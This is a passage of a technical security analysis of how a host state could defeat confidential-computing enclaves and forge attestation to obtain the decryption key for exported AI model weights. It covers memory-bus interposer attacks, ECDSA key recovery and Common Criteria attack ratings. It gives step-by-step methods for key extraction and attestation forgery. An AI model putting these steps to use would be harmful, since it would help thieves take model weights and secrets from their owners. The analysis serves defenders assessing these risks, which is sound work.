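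The same trick can expose a signing key. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the signer has a secret key *d* and draws a fresh secret number *k* for each signature. From *k* the signer computes a public number *r*, and then

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *z* is a fingerprint of the message, *n* is a public constant, and "mod *n*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and compute the key:

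*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*

With toy values of *n* = 101, *z* = 55, *r* = 20 and *s* = 67, an attacker who learns that *k* = 39 can calculate the signing key. First, *sk* − *z* is 67 × 39 − 55 = 2558, which leaves a remainder of 33 when divided by 101. The inverse of 20 is 96, because 20 × 96 = 1920 leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 33 by 96 gives 3168, which leaves a remainder of 37, so the signing key is 37.

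The attacker gets *k* from the bus. To compute *r*, the program multiplies a fixed point *G* on a curve by *k*. To save work, it reads *k* two binary digits at a time and looks up the matching multiple of *G* in a small table it has just prepared. For example, if *k* is 39, or 100111 in binary, the program splits it into 10, 01 and 11, which are 2, 1 and 3, and looks up 2*G*, *G* and 3*G*. In this example, every table entry passes through the same working slot in memory.

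| Stage | What the program writes to the slot | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the table | 0*G*, 1*G*, 2*G*, 3*G*, in that order | A1, 5E, C8, 07 |
| Signing | 2*G*, 1*G*, 3*G* | C8, 5E, 07 |

The program fills the table in a publicly known order, so the observer can label the first four ciphertexts 0, 1, 2 and 3. The three ciphertexts recorded during signing then match the labels 2, 1, 3, in that order, which gives *k* = 39 and lets the observer compute the key.

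Chuang and colleagues describe their attack on Intel's enclaves in the same terms. They build a dictionary of ciphertexts for a table with public contents, match the private lookups against it, and recover an attestation key from a single signing operation. Constant-time code, which defends against older side channels by taking the same steps whatever the secret is, does not prevent this. It hides *k* from someone who times the program, but it still writes different values to memory for different values of *k*.

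The weights are much harder to read this way. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, which allows far too many combinations for a dictionary, and the thief has no known plaintext for labeling the entries. A passive observer would do better to target a key.

### Recording the bus and redirecting addresses

A passive interposer copies the signals between the processor and the memory module without changing them, so a check for altered data does not detect it.

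An active attack changes where data goes. Suppose a processor has eight memory addresses, 0 to 7, and the memory module ignores the first of the three binary digits in each address. Addresses 1 (001) and 5 (101) then lead to the same memory cell, an effect called aliasing. If an enclave owns address 1, the processor blocks all other software from using it but lets the attacker's software use address 5. By reading address 5, the attacker gets the ciphertext that the enclave stored at address 1.

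The attacker can also save this ciphertext and write it back later. The enclave then reads its old data at address 1, and the data decrypts correctly because neither the key nor the address has changed. If that address holds the fingerprint for an attestation report, the attacker can load a tampered program and replace its fingerprint with an approved program's.

Some Intel processors can store a short check value beside each line of memory, computed from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key. A line that an attacker has forged will fail the check. But the check value does not include a version number, so an old line passes if its old check value is restored with it. A simple aliasing interposer cannot restore the check value, which protects Intel's TDX (its enclaves for whole virtual machines) from the cheapest active devices. A more elaborate interposer could in theory get past the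 check by replaying both the data and the check value.

### Five experiments

| Experiment | Enclave and memory | Equipment price | Access and privileges | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2019, presented 2020) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | $170,000 to buy an analyzer, or from $6,500 a month to rent one | Interposer; administrator rights to change the SGX driver | Data from a spell checker and a database |
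| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 and DDR5 modules | About $10 | One-time access to a memory module; control of the host's software | False attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | About $50 | Interposer; control of the host's software | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Interposer; control of the host's software; slowed memory | An attestation key |
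| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer; modified operating system kernel | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD enclave |

Membuster, by Lee and colleagues, used memory addresses rather than repeated ciphertext. Processors encrypt the data they send to memory but not the addresses, so the researchers recorded which addresses the processor asked for. A spell checker, for example, looks in different places for different words, and one uninterrupted run was enough to reveal most of the sensitive data. The attack worked on the older SGX, which has stronger encryption than the newer version. It would probably reveal little about a model's weights, because a typical layer reads all of its weights in the same order whatever their values are.

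BadRAM did not need an interposer. Each memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size for the processor to read. De Meulemeester and colleagues rewrote that chip's data to overstate the size, and the surplus addresses became aliases of real ones. *When Memory Lies*, an abstract for a talk on BadRAM, argues that chip makers made the newer encryption weaker so that it could protect more memory, and that enclaves now depend on access controls that a misconfigured memory controller can bypass.

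Intel's newer enclaves resisted BadRAM. According to *Rogue Memory*, a copy of the attack's website, trusted firmware on these machines looks for aliases at startup, and extra data in memory tracks which addresses are protected. AMD then added a startup check too. In their May 2025 slides, De Meulemeester and colleagues asked whether a startup check is enough, since an attacker might create the alias after it finishes.

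Several of the same researchers then built Battering RAM, which does this. Its interposer leaves addresses unchanged while the server starts, then redirects them later. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, says the device costs under 50 euros and that the team extracted sensitive information from "highly protected cloud servers". Jo Van Bulck, one of the researchers, said an attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

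WireTap came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Keysight (2025), an article by a test-equipment maker, describes how the team slowed down an Intel server's memory and used a passive interposer and a logic analyzer on it. Extracting the key took about 45 minutes, according to *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, a news summary. The same group then targeted DDR5 with TEE.fail, which Schneier describes as a three-minute attack. The Intel server in that experiment had the status "UpToDate", meaning Intel's attestation system rated it fully patched and trustworthy.

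### How far the price fell

Chuang and colleagues write that earlier work put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000 and that such figures are "vastly overestimated". The $170,000 figure is the Membuster paper's purchase price for one analyzer with 64 GiB of recording memory. The same passage lists two other analyzers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so someone who needed the equipment for only a few weeks in 2019 could have rented it for several thousand dollars. Compared with renting, the price has fallen by a factor of at least six or seven, rather than the factor of 170 implied by the purchase price.

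The attackers also need to record less than before. Lee and colleagues calculated that the addresses alone on an ordinary DDR4 bus produce 4.47 GiB of recordings per second, which fills a 64 GiB analyzer in about 14 seconds. The data lines produce four times as much. Membuster had to search a long recording for useful patterns, so it needed a fast analyzer with a large memory. In TEE.fail, the attackers controlled when the enclave ran and started recording when the secret crossed the bus, so an outdated analyzer not designed for this use was good enough.

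These prices cover equipment but not labor. The TEE.fail team had to work out how an Intel processor spreads its addresses across the memory modules, which takes skilled people and time. But they have since published their results, so a later attacker does not have to start from nothing.

### What DDR5 and ciphertext hiding changed

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4, so for a few weeks in the autumn of 2025 the newest servers, which use DDR5, seemed safe from interposers. DDR5 runs faster and divides each module into two channels. Intel requires at least eight modules to enable SGX or TDX, so a server has at least 16 channels, and the TEE.fail equipment could monitor only one of them.

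Chuang and colleagues got around this with software. They modified the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted on the channel they were watching. They kept emptying the processor's caches to force the data across the bus, and they advanced the enclave in small steps timed to match the analyzer. DDR5 had made the signals harder to capture, but the encryption was still deterministic.

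AMD's ciphertext hiding protects against a different attacker, the hypervisor. On older AMD processors, a hypervisor could read an enclave's ciphertext directly from memory, without special hardware, and look for repetitions. CipherLeaks, a 2021 attack that Asad and colleagues cite, used this to break constant-time cryptography. Zen 5, AMD's newest generation when the TEE.fail team tested it, can block the hypervisor from reading this ciphertext. Intel has a similar feature, which returns a fixed pattern when outside software tries to read an enclave's memory.

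Both features control what the processor gives to software. The processor still has to send the real ciphertext over the bus to the memory modules, and an interposer on the bus captures it. On a Zen 5 server with this feature, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside an enclave.

### Which limits bind an operator

An attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out remote hackers. In *TEE Anchor*, a proposal for proving which organization manages a server, Sakurai (2026) reasons that stricter guarding makes the attacks harder. That is true for outsiders, but an operator employs the guards and technicians. Sakurai does not consider attackers with physical access to a server managed by the organization that vouches for it. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, include cloud provider employees among the people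 who might use Membuster.

Wombatech reports that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to control the operating system. A burglar would need a second break-in to get that control, but an operator already has it, so Humain would meet both conditions from the start. At Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and Oracle operate the machines, Emirati inspectors could reach the hardware but would not automatically control the software. They would need help from inside the company, a separate hack, or a server they could take away and start with their own operating system.

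The need to slow the memory is a smaller obstacle. Lee and colleagues note that some machines let an attacker lower the memory's clock rate in the startup settings. An operator controls these settings and can tolerate a slow server for an hour.

The experiments were also easier because the researchers worked in a laboratory, where they owned their machines, chose what ran on them, and could restart them after a mistake. According to Chuang and colleagues, companies that rely on enclaves often cite such conditions to argue that the attacks are impractical. That argument is reasonable for an intruder who has ten minutes in a server hall, but an operator can take a machine out of service, move it to a workshop and try as often as necessary. The operator can also attack a signing key when the machine isn't running anyone's model.

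An operator still faces some limits. The interposer must be installed before the server starts, so a running machine has to be shut down first. A passive attack works only on secrets with few possible values at any one address, so good programming can remove some targets. All five experiments attacked main processors and their attached memory modules, not the memory of an AI accelerator. However, the main processor's enclave usually handles the decrypted weights before they reach the accelerator.

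Whether an interposer can extract the attestation key also depends on the enclave's design. Intel's enclaves keep the key in main memory, as Sakurai notes, so TEE.fail could extract it. AMD's security processor does not expose its attestation key in this way. The keys that Chuang and colleagues took from the AMD server belonged to a program inside the enclave, so an operator who wanted to forge AMD's attestation would have needed another method.

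### How the chip makers replied

AMD had fixed BadRAM, but it declined to fix the interposer attacks. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM, AMD says it plans no mitigations because the attack lies outside the published threat model. It gave the same answer to TEE.fail four weeks later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

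Intel took the same position in its 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, stating that the research does not change its view that such attacks are out of scope. The announcement lists the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon Scalable server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot repair the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions). Processors already installed in a data center will therefore keep this weakness for as long as they are in use.

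In November 2025, a month after the TEE.fail disclosure, Intel published the first version of its memory-protection paper, which describes the encryption as a codebook. The paper offers a partial remedy: programmers can mix random values into sensitive data before storing it, so that equal secrets no longer produce equal ciphertexts. The program needs new random values for every write, because adding randomness once only makes the attacker's dictionary larger. This uses extra memory and may be practical for a few keys, but hardly for every program that runs in an enclave.

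Intel's publicity has been less careful. In May 2026, Bryant (2026), who is responsible for incident response at Intel, compared the company's security record with AMD's in *Breaking the Root of Trust*. Bryant discussed attacks that break enclaves' isolation or cryptographic foundations, and wrote that outsiders had found "no such issues" on Intel's latest platforms. That statement is accurate only if physical attacks are excluded. The article does not mention TEE.fail, although Intel's own announcement had named Xeon 6 seven months earlier.

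NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks. TEE.fail affected NVIDIA's confidential computing without tapping NVIDIA's chips, because the team could forge the attestation of the Intel processor that works alongside the GPU.

For a model owner, "out of scope" means the maker will not fix the problem. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

### New attacks in 2026

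Two of the newer attacks reduce what an attacker needs. One of them, *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026), uses memory aliasing against TrustZone, the enclave technology in many ARM processors. The paper reports the first such attack that works from an ordinary program, without access to the operating system's kernel. The result does not carry over directly to the server enclaves that would hold a frontier model, because they use a different technology. But it shows that some attacks of this kind do not require control of the kernel.

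*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes a software attack that needs no hardware. The attack changes the stack pointer of an AMD enclave, a value that helps determine which instruction the program runs next. According to Bryant, a malicious host could use the attack to take over the enclave completely, though the official severity rating is low.

For model weights, the most serious of the new results may be *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), because it extracts the attestation secret from AMD's hardware, which TEE.fail did not do. The attack targets Milan, a generation of AMD server processors released in 2021. The researchers first exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on the security processor. They then used weak access controls on the chip's fuses to read the seed from which AMD derives the attestation keys. Each firmware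 version has its own key, but all of them derive from this seed, so a thief who has it can sign as if the chip were running the newest version.

The whole attack runs in software, so an operator with a Milan server would not have to open the case. A model owner can respond by refusing to release keys to Milan processors. TEE.fail is harder to avoid by choosing other hardware because, according to Chuang and colleagues, it affects nearly all the server enclaves on the market.

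## From one extracted key to the model weights

A data center operator stores the encrypted weights on its own disks, so a host state needs only the decryption key, which is a few dozen bytes long, to take the model. The host can read the key out of the enclave that legitimately received it, or forge an attestation so that the owner's key server sends the key to an unprotected computer. An interposer makes both attacks possible on Intel servers. The two attacks need different defenses because the attestation report is genuine in the first and forged in the second.

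### Reading the key out of a genuine enclave

The host can record the message in which the key server sends the decryption key to the enclave. If the host then learns the enclave's one-time private key from the memory bus, it can decrypt the recorded message and use the key inside to decrypt the model weights on its disks.

Chuang and colleagues carried out a very similar attack on Secret, a blockchain that runs private contracts inside SGX enclaves. All of its validators, the computers that keep the network running, share one master key. They used their interposer to read a private key from a single validator's enclave, which gave them the network's master key. They had already extracted an Intel key and could have forged an attestation instead, but they attacked the validator's enclave directly to show that securing Intel's attestation enclaves would not be enough.

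A passive interposer would have difficulty recovering the weights' decryption key. The key is random, so on the bus it appears as one or two blocks of ciphertext that match nothing in a dictionary of known ciphertexts. The one-time private key is probably easier to get, because a typical program processes it a few bits at a time. Mixing fresh random values into stored secrets would make the private key harder to recover, but it would not necessarily stop an active interposer such as Battering RAM, which does not need a dictionary.

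The key server cannot detect this attack by checking the report more carefully, because the agreed program is running in a genuine enclave on an approved machine and the signature is valid. If the host misses the secret the first time, it can restart the enclave and try again, but each restart adds a request to the owner's log.

### Forging an attestation

An attacker can forge a report without running the owner's program. On an Intel server, one of Intel's own enclaves holds a secret called the Provisioning Certification Key, for which Intel issues a certificate. Both SGX and TDX depend on this key, which certifies the attestation key that signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted it and used it to certify attestation keys of their own, which let them sign any report they liked on any computer.

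A host state with such a key could take the weights in five steps:

1. The host generates a pair of keys on an ordinary computer.
2. It writes a report containing its own public key and the fingerprint of the agreed program. It knows the fingerprint because it has the program file.
3. It signs the report and sends it to the model owner's key server.
4. The server finds that the signature leads back to Intel and that the fingerprint is on its list. It encrypts the weights' decryption key with the host's public key and sends it over.
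5. The host opens the message with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The computer needs enough disk space for the model, but it doesn't need an enclave or an accelerator. The attacker doesn't have to collect terabytes of weights from a memory bus.

Researchers have carried out equivalent steps against a live system, though not against a model owner. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the WireTap team joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the network's secret seed. The post also describes how the TEE.fail team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A forger can therefore fill in whatever measurements the key server expects.

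Generating the weights' key inside the enclave, as RAND recommends, does not help much because the owner still learns from an attestation report which public key to use. If the report is false, the owner encrypts the weights for the thief. Keeping the key server offline between uses, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, only limits when the host can act, and the host knows when a legitimate request is due because it starts the enclaves.

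### Why NVIDIA's protection depends on the processor beside it

An extracted Intel key also undermines the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs, even if nobody has touched a GPU. Each GPU has its own identity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, explains that the GPU derives an attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, asks an NVIDIA service whether they are all still valid, and then reads the GPU's signed report.

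A valid GPU report is good evidence that a genuine GPU in a known state exists somewhere, but much weaker evidence about which computer that GPU is connected to. The model owner relies on the main processor to establish that connection. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs require an enclave on the main processor, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), and software inside that enclave sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU. The owner trusts this software because the processor has signed a report about it. A host that can forge the processor's report can run any software and attach a report from a real GPU elsewhere in the building.

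Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running applications inside TDX enclaves. They presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. They then attacked two dstack applications: a tool that hosts interactive programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran without any enclave protection.

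This demonstration involved one toolkit and two small applications, and the researchers did not take a frontier model's weights. But a model owner's key server would face the same problem if it checked the GPU and the processor through two separate reports. Requiring a fresh random number in the GPU's report, a common defense against replayed messages, does not obviously help, because an operator with thousands of real GPUs can pass the number to one of them.

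NVIDIA has since strengthened the GPU side. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 leaves its own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, and that the newer B100 encrypts both. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), with GPUs of the B100's generation the weights are protected on the processor, on the connection to the GPU, in the GPU's memory and on the links between GPUs. This should defeat someone who taps those links. It does not stop a host that forges a processor report, because that host gets the decryption key before any weights reach a GPU.

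An accelerator that received the decryption key directly would avoid the dependence, but NVIDIA's GPUs do not work that way at present.

### A root secret lost to software

TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation keys, but the software attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* extracted the seed they are derived from on Milan processors. That seed is so valuable because of how AMD derives its keys.

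AMD numbers its firmware versions from 0 to 255. In simplified form, a chip starts with a secret seed *S* and hashes it once for every step down from 255, so the secret for version *v* is

*S*ᵥ = *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*S*)

where *H* is the hash function and the exponent gives the number of times the chip applies it. Version 20 gets the value after 235 hashes, and version 19 gets the value after 236. Anyone can run a hash forward but not backward, so a thief who breaks version 19 can compute the secret for version 18 but not for version 20. A model owner who learns of a flaw in version 19 can therefore demand version 20, and a chip still running the flawed firmware cannot produce the right signature.

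All of this fails if somebody obtains *S*. To extract it, the researchers needed full control of the host's software and had to replace the motherboard's firmware, which they did through the server's remote management controller. An operator has this access from the start. With one Milan server, it could forge attestations for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet written.

In April 2026 AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier flaw it had already disclosed. This defense is weak because the attack gets around AMD's remedy for that flaw, the version scheme that lets a customer reject old firmware. AMD cannot change the startup code inside the chip, which will still load the old firmware. An attacker can go back to that firmware, extract the seed, and sign as the newest version.

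The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and a new cluster in the Gulf would probably use later processors. The attack would still threaten the weights there if the owner's key server accepted Milan chips, because an attacker needs only a processor that the server accepts, not the kind that runs the model.

### How far one break reaches

If the key server accepts any genuine processor with current firmware, the host can buy a server on the open market and extract a key from it in a laboratory. The data center's locks and cameras would not prevent this. The attack would not involve the American technicians at Stargate UAE, who would have no chance to notice it. Other governments could do the same if they obtained the encrypted weights. The weights would be only as safe as the weakest processor the key server accepts, wherever that processor is.

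The model owner can prevent this by keeping a list of accepted machines. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to the unique identifier of one modern server processor, so a stolen key remains tied to the chip it came from, as Sakurai points out. If that chip is not on the list, the key server refuses the request even though the signature is valid. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and the blockchain networks have largely adopted them. According to the Ritual engineer's post, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks already restricted who could join or began to do so.

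A list forces the attacker to break one of the listed machines. That is a serious obstacle for a foreign intelligence service with no access to the building, but a host state can physically access any of them.

In a data center with 1,000 listed servers that can each load the complete model, a host that extracts a key from one server can forge a report in that server's name, obtain the decryption key and read the whole model. Even if the other 999 servers remain secure, the host has all the weights, because every server holds the same ones. By contrast, a thief who broke into one server to steal customers' conversations would get only the conversations on that machine.

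More servers can make the owner's position worse. If a thief has a probability *p* of breaking any given server in a year, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* servers falls is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 servers, the total risk is about 9.5% if *p* is 1 in 10,000 and about 63% if *p* is 1 in 1,000. To keep the total risk below 1%, the owner would need to hold *p* to about 1 in 100,000.

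A host state can choose its targets and learn from each failure, so its attempts would not be independent. Suppose the attack works on only one server in ten and ruins the others. After attacking 22 servers, the host would have a 90% chance of at least one success and would have used up about 2% of the building's machines. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that an unreliable attack can be good enough for an attacker with many listed servers.

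According to the Ritual engineer, adding operators helps keep results correct, because when several run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong answer. But it also makes secrets harder to keep, because each operator that holds a secret is one more place from which it can leak.

Giving every server its own decryption key does not change this, since each encrypted copy decrypts to the same weights. Splitting the model might help somewhat. If eight servers each held a different eighth of the weights under a separate key, the host would have to extract eight keys instead of one, though all eight machines would be in the same building.

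### Proof that a machine stands in a trusted place

An attestation report identifies a program and a processor but not their location, so the same report could come from a guarded data center or a basement. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap by tying each report to a known data center. Several proposals now attempt something similar.

Rezabek and colleagues use a second security chip in the same server, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what the server loaded at startup. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the enclave includes a fingerprint of the TPM's key in its report. The verifier then checks that the two chips' records agree. The check is meant to catch an attacker who runs an enclave at home while forwarding questions to the TPM of an honest cloud server. The team built a prototype on Google's cloud.

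Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, is simpler. The owner of a fleet of servers signs a statement for each machine's identifier, and the verifier looks for the same identifier in the attestation report (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, *Mind the Gap*, 2026). Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, works much the same way but covers Intel, AMD and ARM enclaves. Any organization can issue its certificates, and checking one added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

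The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that keeps a shared database of cloud hardware, instead has its members visit a machine and confirm who controls it. The group has planned two more automated levels of checking, but the Ritual engineer reports that only the human visits are in operation.

| Proposal | What the verifier checks | Who vouches for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof of Cloud* | That the enclave and the TPM belong to the same server | The cloud provider |
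| Platform Ownership Endorsement | That the machine's identifier has a signed statement from its owner | The company that owns the servers |
| TEE Anchor | That the processor's identifier matches a certificate | Any organization that manages the machine |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | That the processor's identifier is in a shared database | Members who have visited the machine |

All four stop a thief from passing off a machine in a basement as one in a reputable data center. This protection matters for blockchains, where anyone can offer a server under a pseudonym. For exported weights, they would keep out foreign governments and criminals who have no access to the site.

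None of them protects against the people who run the site. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They reason that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. Their threat model excludes physical tampering with the hardware, and therefore forged hardware signatures. Sakurai makes the same assumption and leaves guarding the machines to the organization.

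A state-owned operator such as Humain would have to vouch for servers that its own government might be attacking. Its certificates would still be accurate, because the servers would be where Humain said they were. At Stargate UAE, an American company could sign the certificates in good faith, and they would remain valid even if an Emirati inspector used an interposer. Guards protect the owner of the weights only if they would keep the attacker out, and guards in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh cannot refuse their own state.

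The argument from reputation is also weaker for a government, which has no cloud customers to lose. The Gulf states want more American chips, which is a reason to expect restraint from them, but that reason would apply with or without a certificate.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that a dishonest operator could remove a certified machine from its facility and keep using it elsewhere. The machine would still pass the check until the certificate expired or the operator updated its own records. The check covers one moment and relies on the operator's records. A host state might not even move the machine, since it can set up a workshop in the building.

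The Ritual engineer writes that customers must expect a government to defeat the enclaves if it has jurisdiction over the machines and all the communication lines. The engineer gives the example of American national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient from telling anyone. The United States issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. One reader objected that the post explains why nobody should trust enclaves against governments, then recommends relying on a few cloud companies. The engineer replied that certificates from those companies do keep the hardware out of an ordinary attacker's hands, but conceded that they do not solve the problem of jurisdiction. The engineer thinks solving it will take hardware that resists its own operator.

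The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google and later moved to Apple. Glaze considers it a mistake to exclude the host from the parties a customer trusts, and says the technology is meant to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive", which is a claim about cost.

An American model owner could still get some use from these schemes in the Gulf. It could record the processors' identifiers in the United States before shipment and issue the certificates itself. That would stop the operator from adding its own machines to the list. The owner would know that every request came in the name of a chip it had once handled, but not what had happened to the chip since.

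### Revocation and key rotation

If the model owner finds out that the host has broken a server, it can revoke that server. TEE Anchor includes a revocation list for this, because an organization can act faster on its own than by reporting the problem to the chip maker and waiting. Intel's scheme lets a server's owner perform a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identifier and makes the old certificates useless. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, the company behind *Proof of Cloud*, notes that this depends on the operator keeping its inventory up to date. A host state could also reset a server and extract the new key the same way it extracted the old one. On Milan, the seed is fixed in the chip, so the key can't be replaced and the model owner can only stop accepting that chip.

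These measures only affect future requests. Suppose the host forges an attestation on March 2, decrypts the weights the same day, and the owner revokes the server on March 10. The key server will refuse that server from March 10 onward, but by then the host has had a readable copy for eight days. It can make more copies and run them on computers that never contact the owner.

Key rotation has the same limit. The owner can encrypt the weights again under a new key and delete the old file from the data center's storage. But the host may have kept a copy of the old file, and the old key will always decrypt it without the owner's approval. Rotation helps only if the thief has the old key but no copy of the old file, which is unlikely if the thief is the operator that stored it.

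Revocation can still protect the next model. If the owner removes the compromised server before sending new weights, the host has to break another machine to get them. A forged report carries the identifier of the processor whose key the host stole, so an owner who recognizes the forgery knows which server to remove.

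## What physical theft costs a host state

A host state needs to break only one listed server to get the whole model, so the claim that confidential computing raises the cost of theft is about the cost of one successful break. Checking it requires knowing what theft would cost without confidential computing, what it costs with it, and who the attacker is.

The direct cost of a physical theft has four parts:

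*C* = *E* + *L* + *A* + *M*

*E* is equipment, *L* is skilled labor, *A* is access to the machine and its operating system, and *M* is the machine time lost while a server is out of service. The sum excludes what the thief would lose if the owner found out. To get access, a burglar might need bribes, false papers and a separate break-in to the operator's network, while a host state needs an order and some officials' time.

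### How evaluators rate an attack

Some of these items are hard to measure in money, because an outsider may be unable to buy an undisturbed week inside a guarded data center at any price. Laboratories that certify security products use points instead. The evaluation method of Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for such certification, rates an attack on five factors and adds the scores.

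| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 within a day, 1 within a week, 2 within a fortnight, 4 within a month; then 3 more for each of the next three months and 2 more for each of the two after those; 19 beyond half a year |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
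| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes both preparation and the attack. Knowledge is "restricted" if companies share it under a confidentiality agreement, and "critical" if only a few individuals have it. The window of opportunity is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day's access and fewer than ten samples of the product, and "moderate" if it needs less than a month's access and fewer than a hundred samples. Equipment is "specialized" if an attacker can buy it without undue effort, and "bespoke" if it is custom-made, restricted in its distribution or very expensive.

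A total of 0 to 9 points means an attacker of "Basic" strength can succeed. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A product with the highest certificate must withstand every attack that scores below 25.

In the standard's example, anyone can walk up to a terminal that requires a PIN of at least four digits, all different. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so finding a four-digit PIN takes about 42 hours on average. A layman can do this without special equipment, so the attack scores only 1 point, for the elapsed time.

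Common Criteria offers the points as a guide and allows evaluators to adjust them. The points have no mathematical basis, so an attack rated at 20 isn't twice as hard as one rated at 10.

### The same interposer, rated for a criminal and for the host

Suppose an attacker uses the published interposer attack to get the attestation key of an Intel server on the model owner's list. The ratings below are judgments, and an evaluator might raise or lower some of them by a level.

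| Factor | Outside criminal | Host state that owns the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Four months, to build the rig, break into the operator's network and get into the building: 13 | Two months, to build the rig and practice: 7 |
| Expertise | Hardware specialists and network intruders: 8 | Hardware specialists: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Which servers the key server accepts, and where they stand: 3 | The operator already knows: 0 |
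| Window of opportunity | Several visits within a month: 4 | Unlimited access: 0 |
| Equipment | A logic analyzer: 4 | A logic analyzer: 4 |
| Total | 32, Beyond High | 17, Moderate |

As far as this attack is concerned, an evaluator could certify the server at the highest of the five levels against the criminal, but would have to refuse it the top two levels against the host state.

Owning the building and controlling the operating system reduce the scores for two factors to zero. They also lower the scores for elapsed time and expertise, because the host doesn't have to break into anything. Only the equipment score stays the same.

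A criminal and a host state differ most clearly in their window of opportunity. Common Criteria gives zero points when the attacker runs no risk of detection during access and can easily get enough specimens. This roughly describes Humain, whose own staff could do the work and whose halls would hold many listed servers. The standard also allows a rating of "none", for example at a site where regular patrols would find an intruder before he finished. Good guards can therefore rule out a criminal's attack, but they wouldn't protect against a state that owns the data center, because they would work for it.

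At Stargate UAE, Emirati inspectors would have to seize a server from its American operators. The score for time, expertise and equipment might stay at 17 points, but the inspectors would also have to find out which servers the owner accepts (3 points), and American staff would see the machine leave (1 point if the inspectors need it for a few hours, 4 if they need it for weeks). The total would be 21 to 24 points, which is rated High. An American operator thus adds 4 to 7 points. By comparison, moving from a logic analyzer to the top equipment level on the scale would add 5.

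Some of these scores may overstate the difficulty of the attack. Chuang and colleagues say that computer hobbyists can build the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. If the host's team needs only proficient people, the total falls from 17 to 14, which is still Moderate. If the team already has a working rig and needs a week instead of two months, the total falls from 17 to 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. The capture took under an hour in WireTap, so it adds almost nothing to the elapsed time.

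ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses a related scale for payment terminals and other sealed devices. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) separately rates the effort of devising an attack and the effort of repeating it from instructions, then adds the two ratings. It also rates the attacker's access to sample devices, and lists signal and protocol analyzers as specialized equipment.

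| Factor on ENISA's scale | Criminal: devising + repeating | Host state: devising + repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 + 3 | 5 + 2 |
| Expertise | 5 + 6 | 2 + 1 |
| Knowledge | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Specimens | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 + 3 | 0 + 0 |
| Total | 37 | 23 |

This scale has different bands from the general scale but gives the same ratings. At 37 points the server resists attackers of High strength, and at 23 it resists only those of Enhanced-Basic strength. For the host, repeating the attack accounts for 11 of the 23 points. The other 12 cover work a state does to break its first server and doesn't have to redo when the next model arrives.

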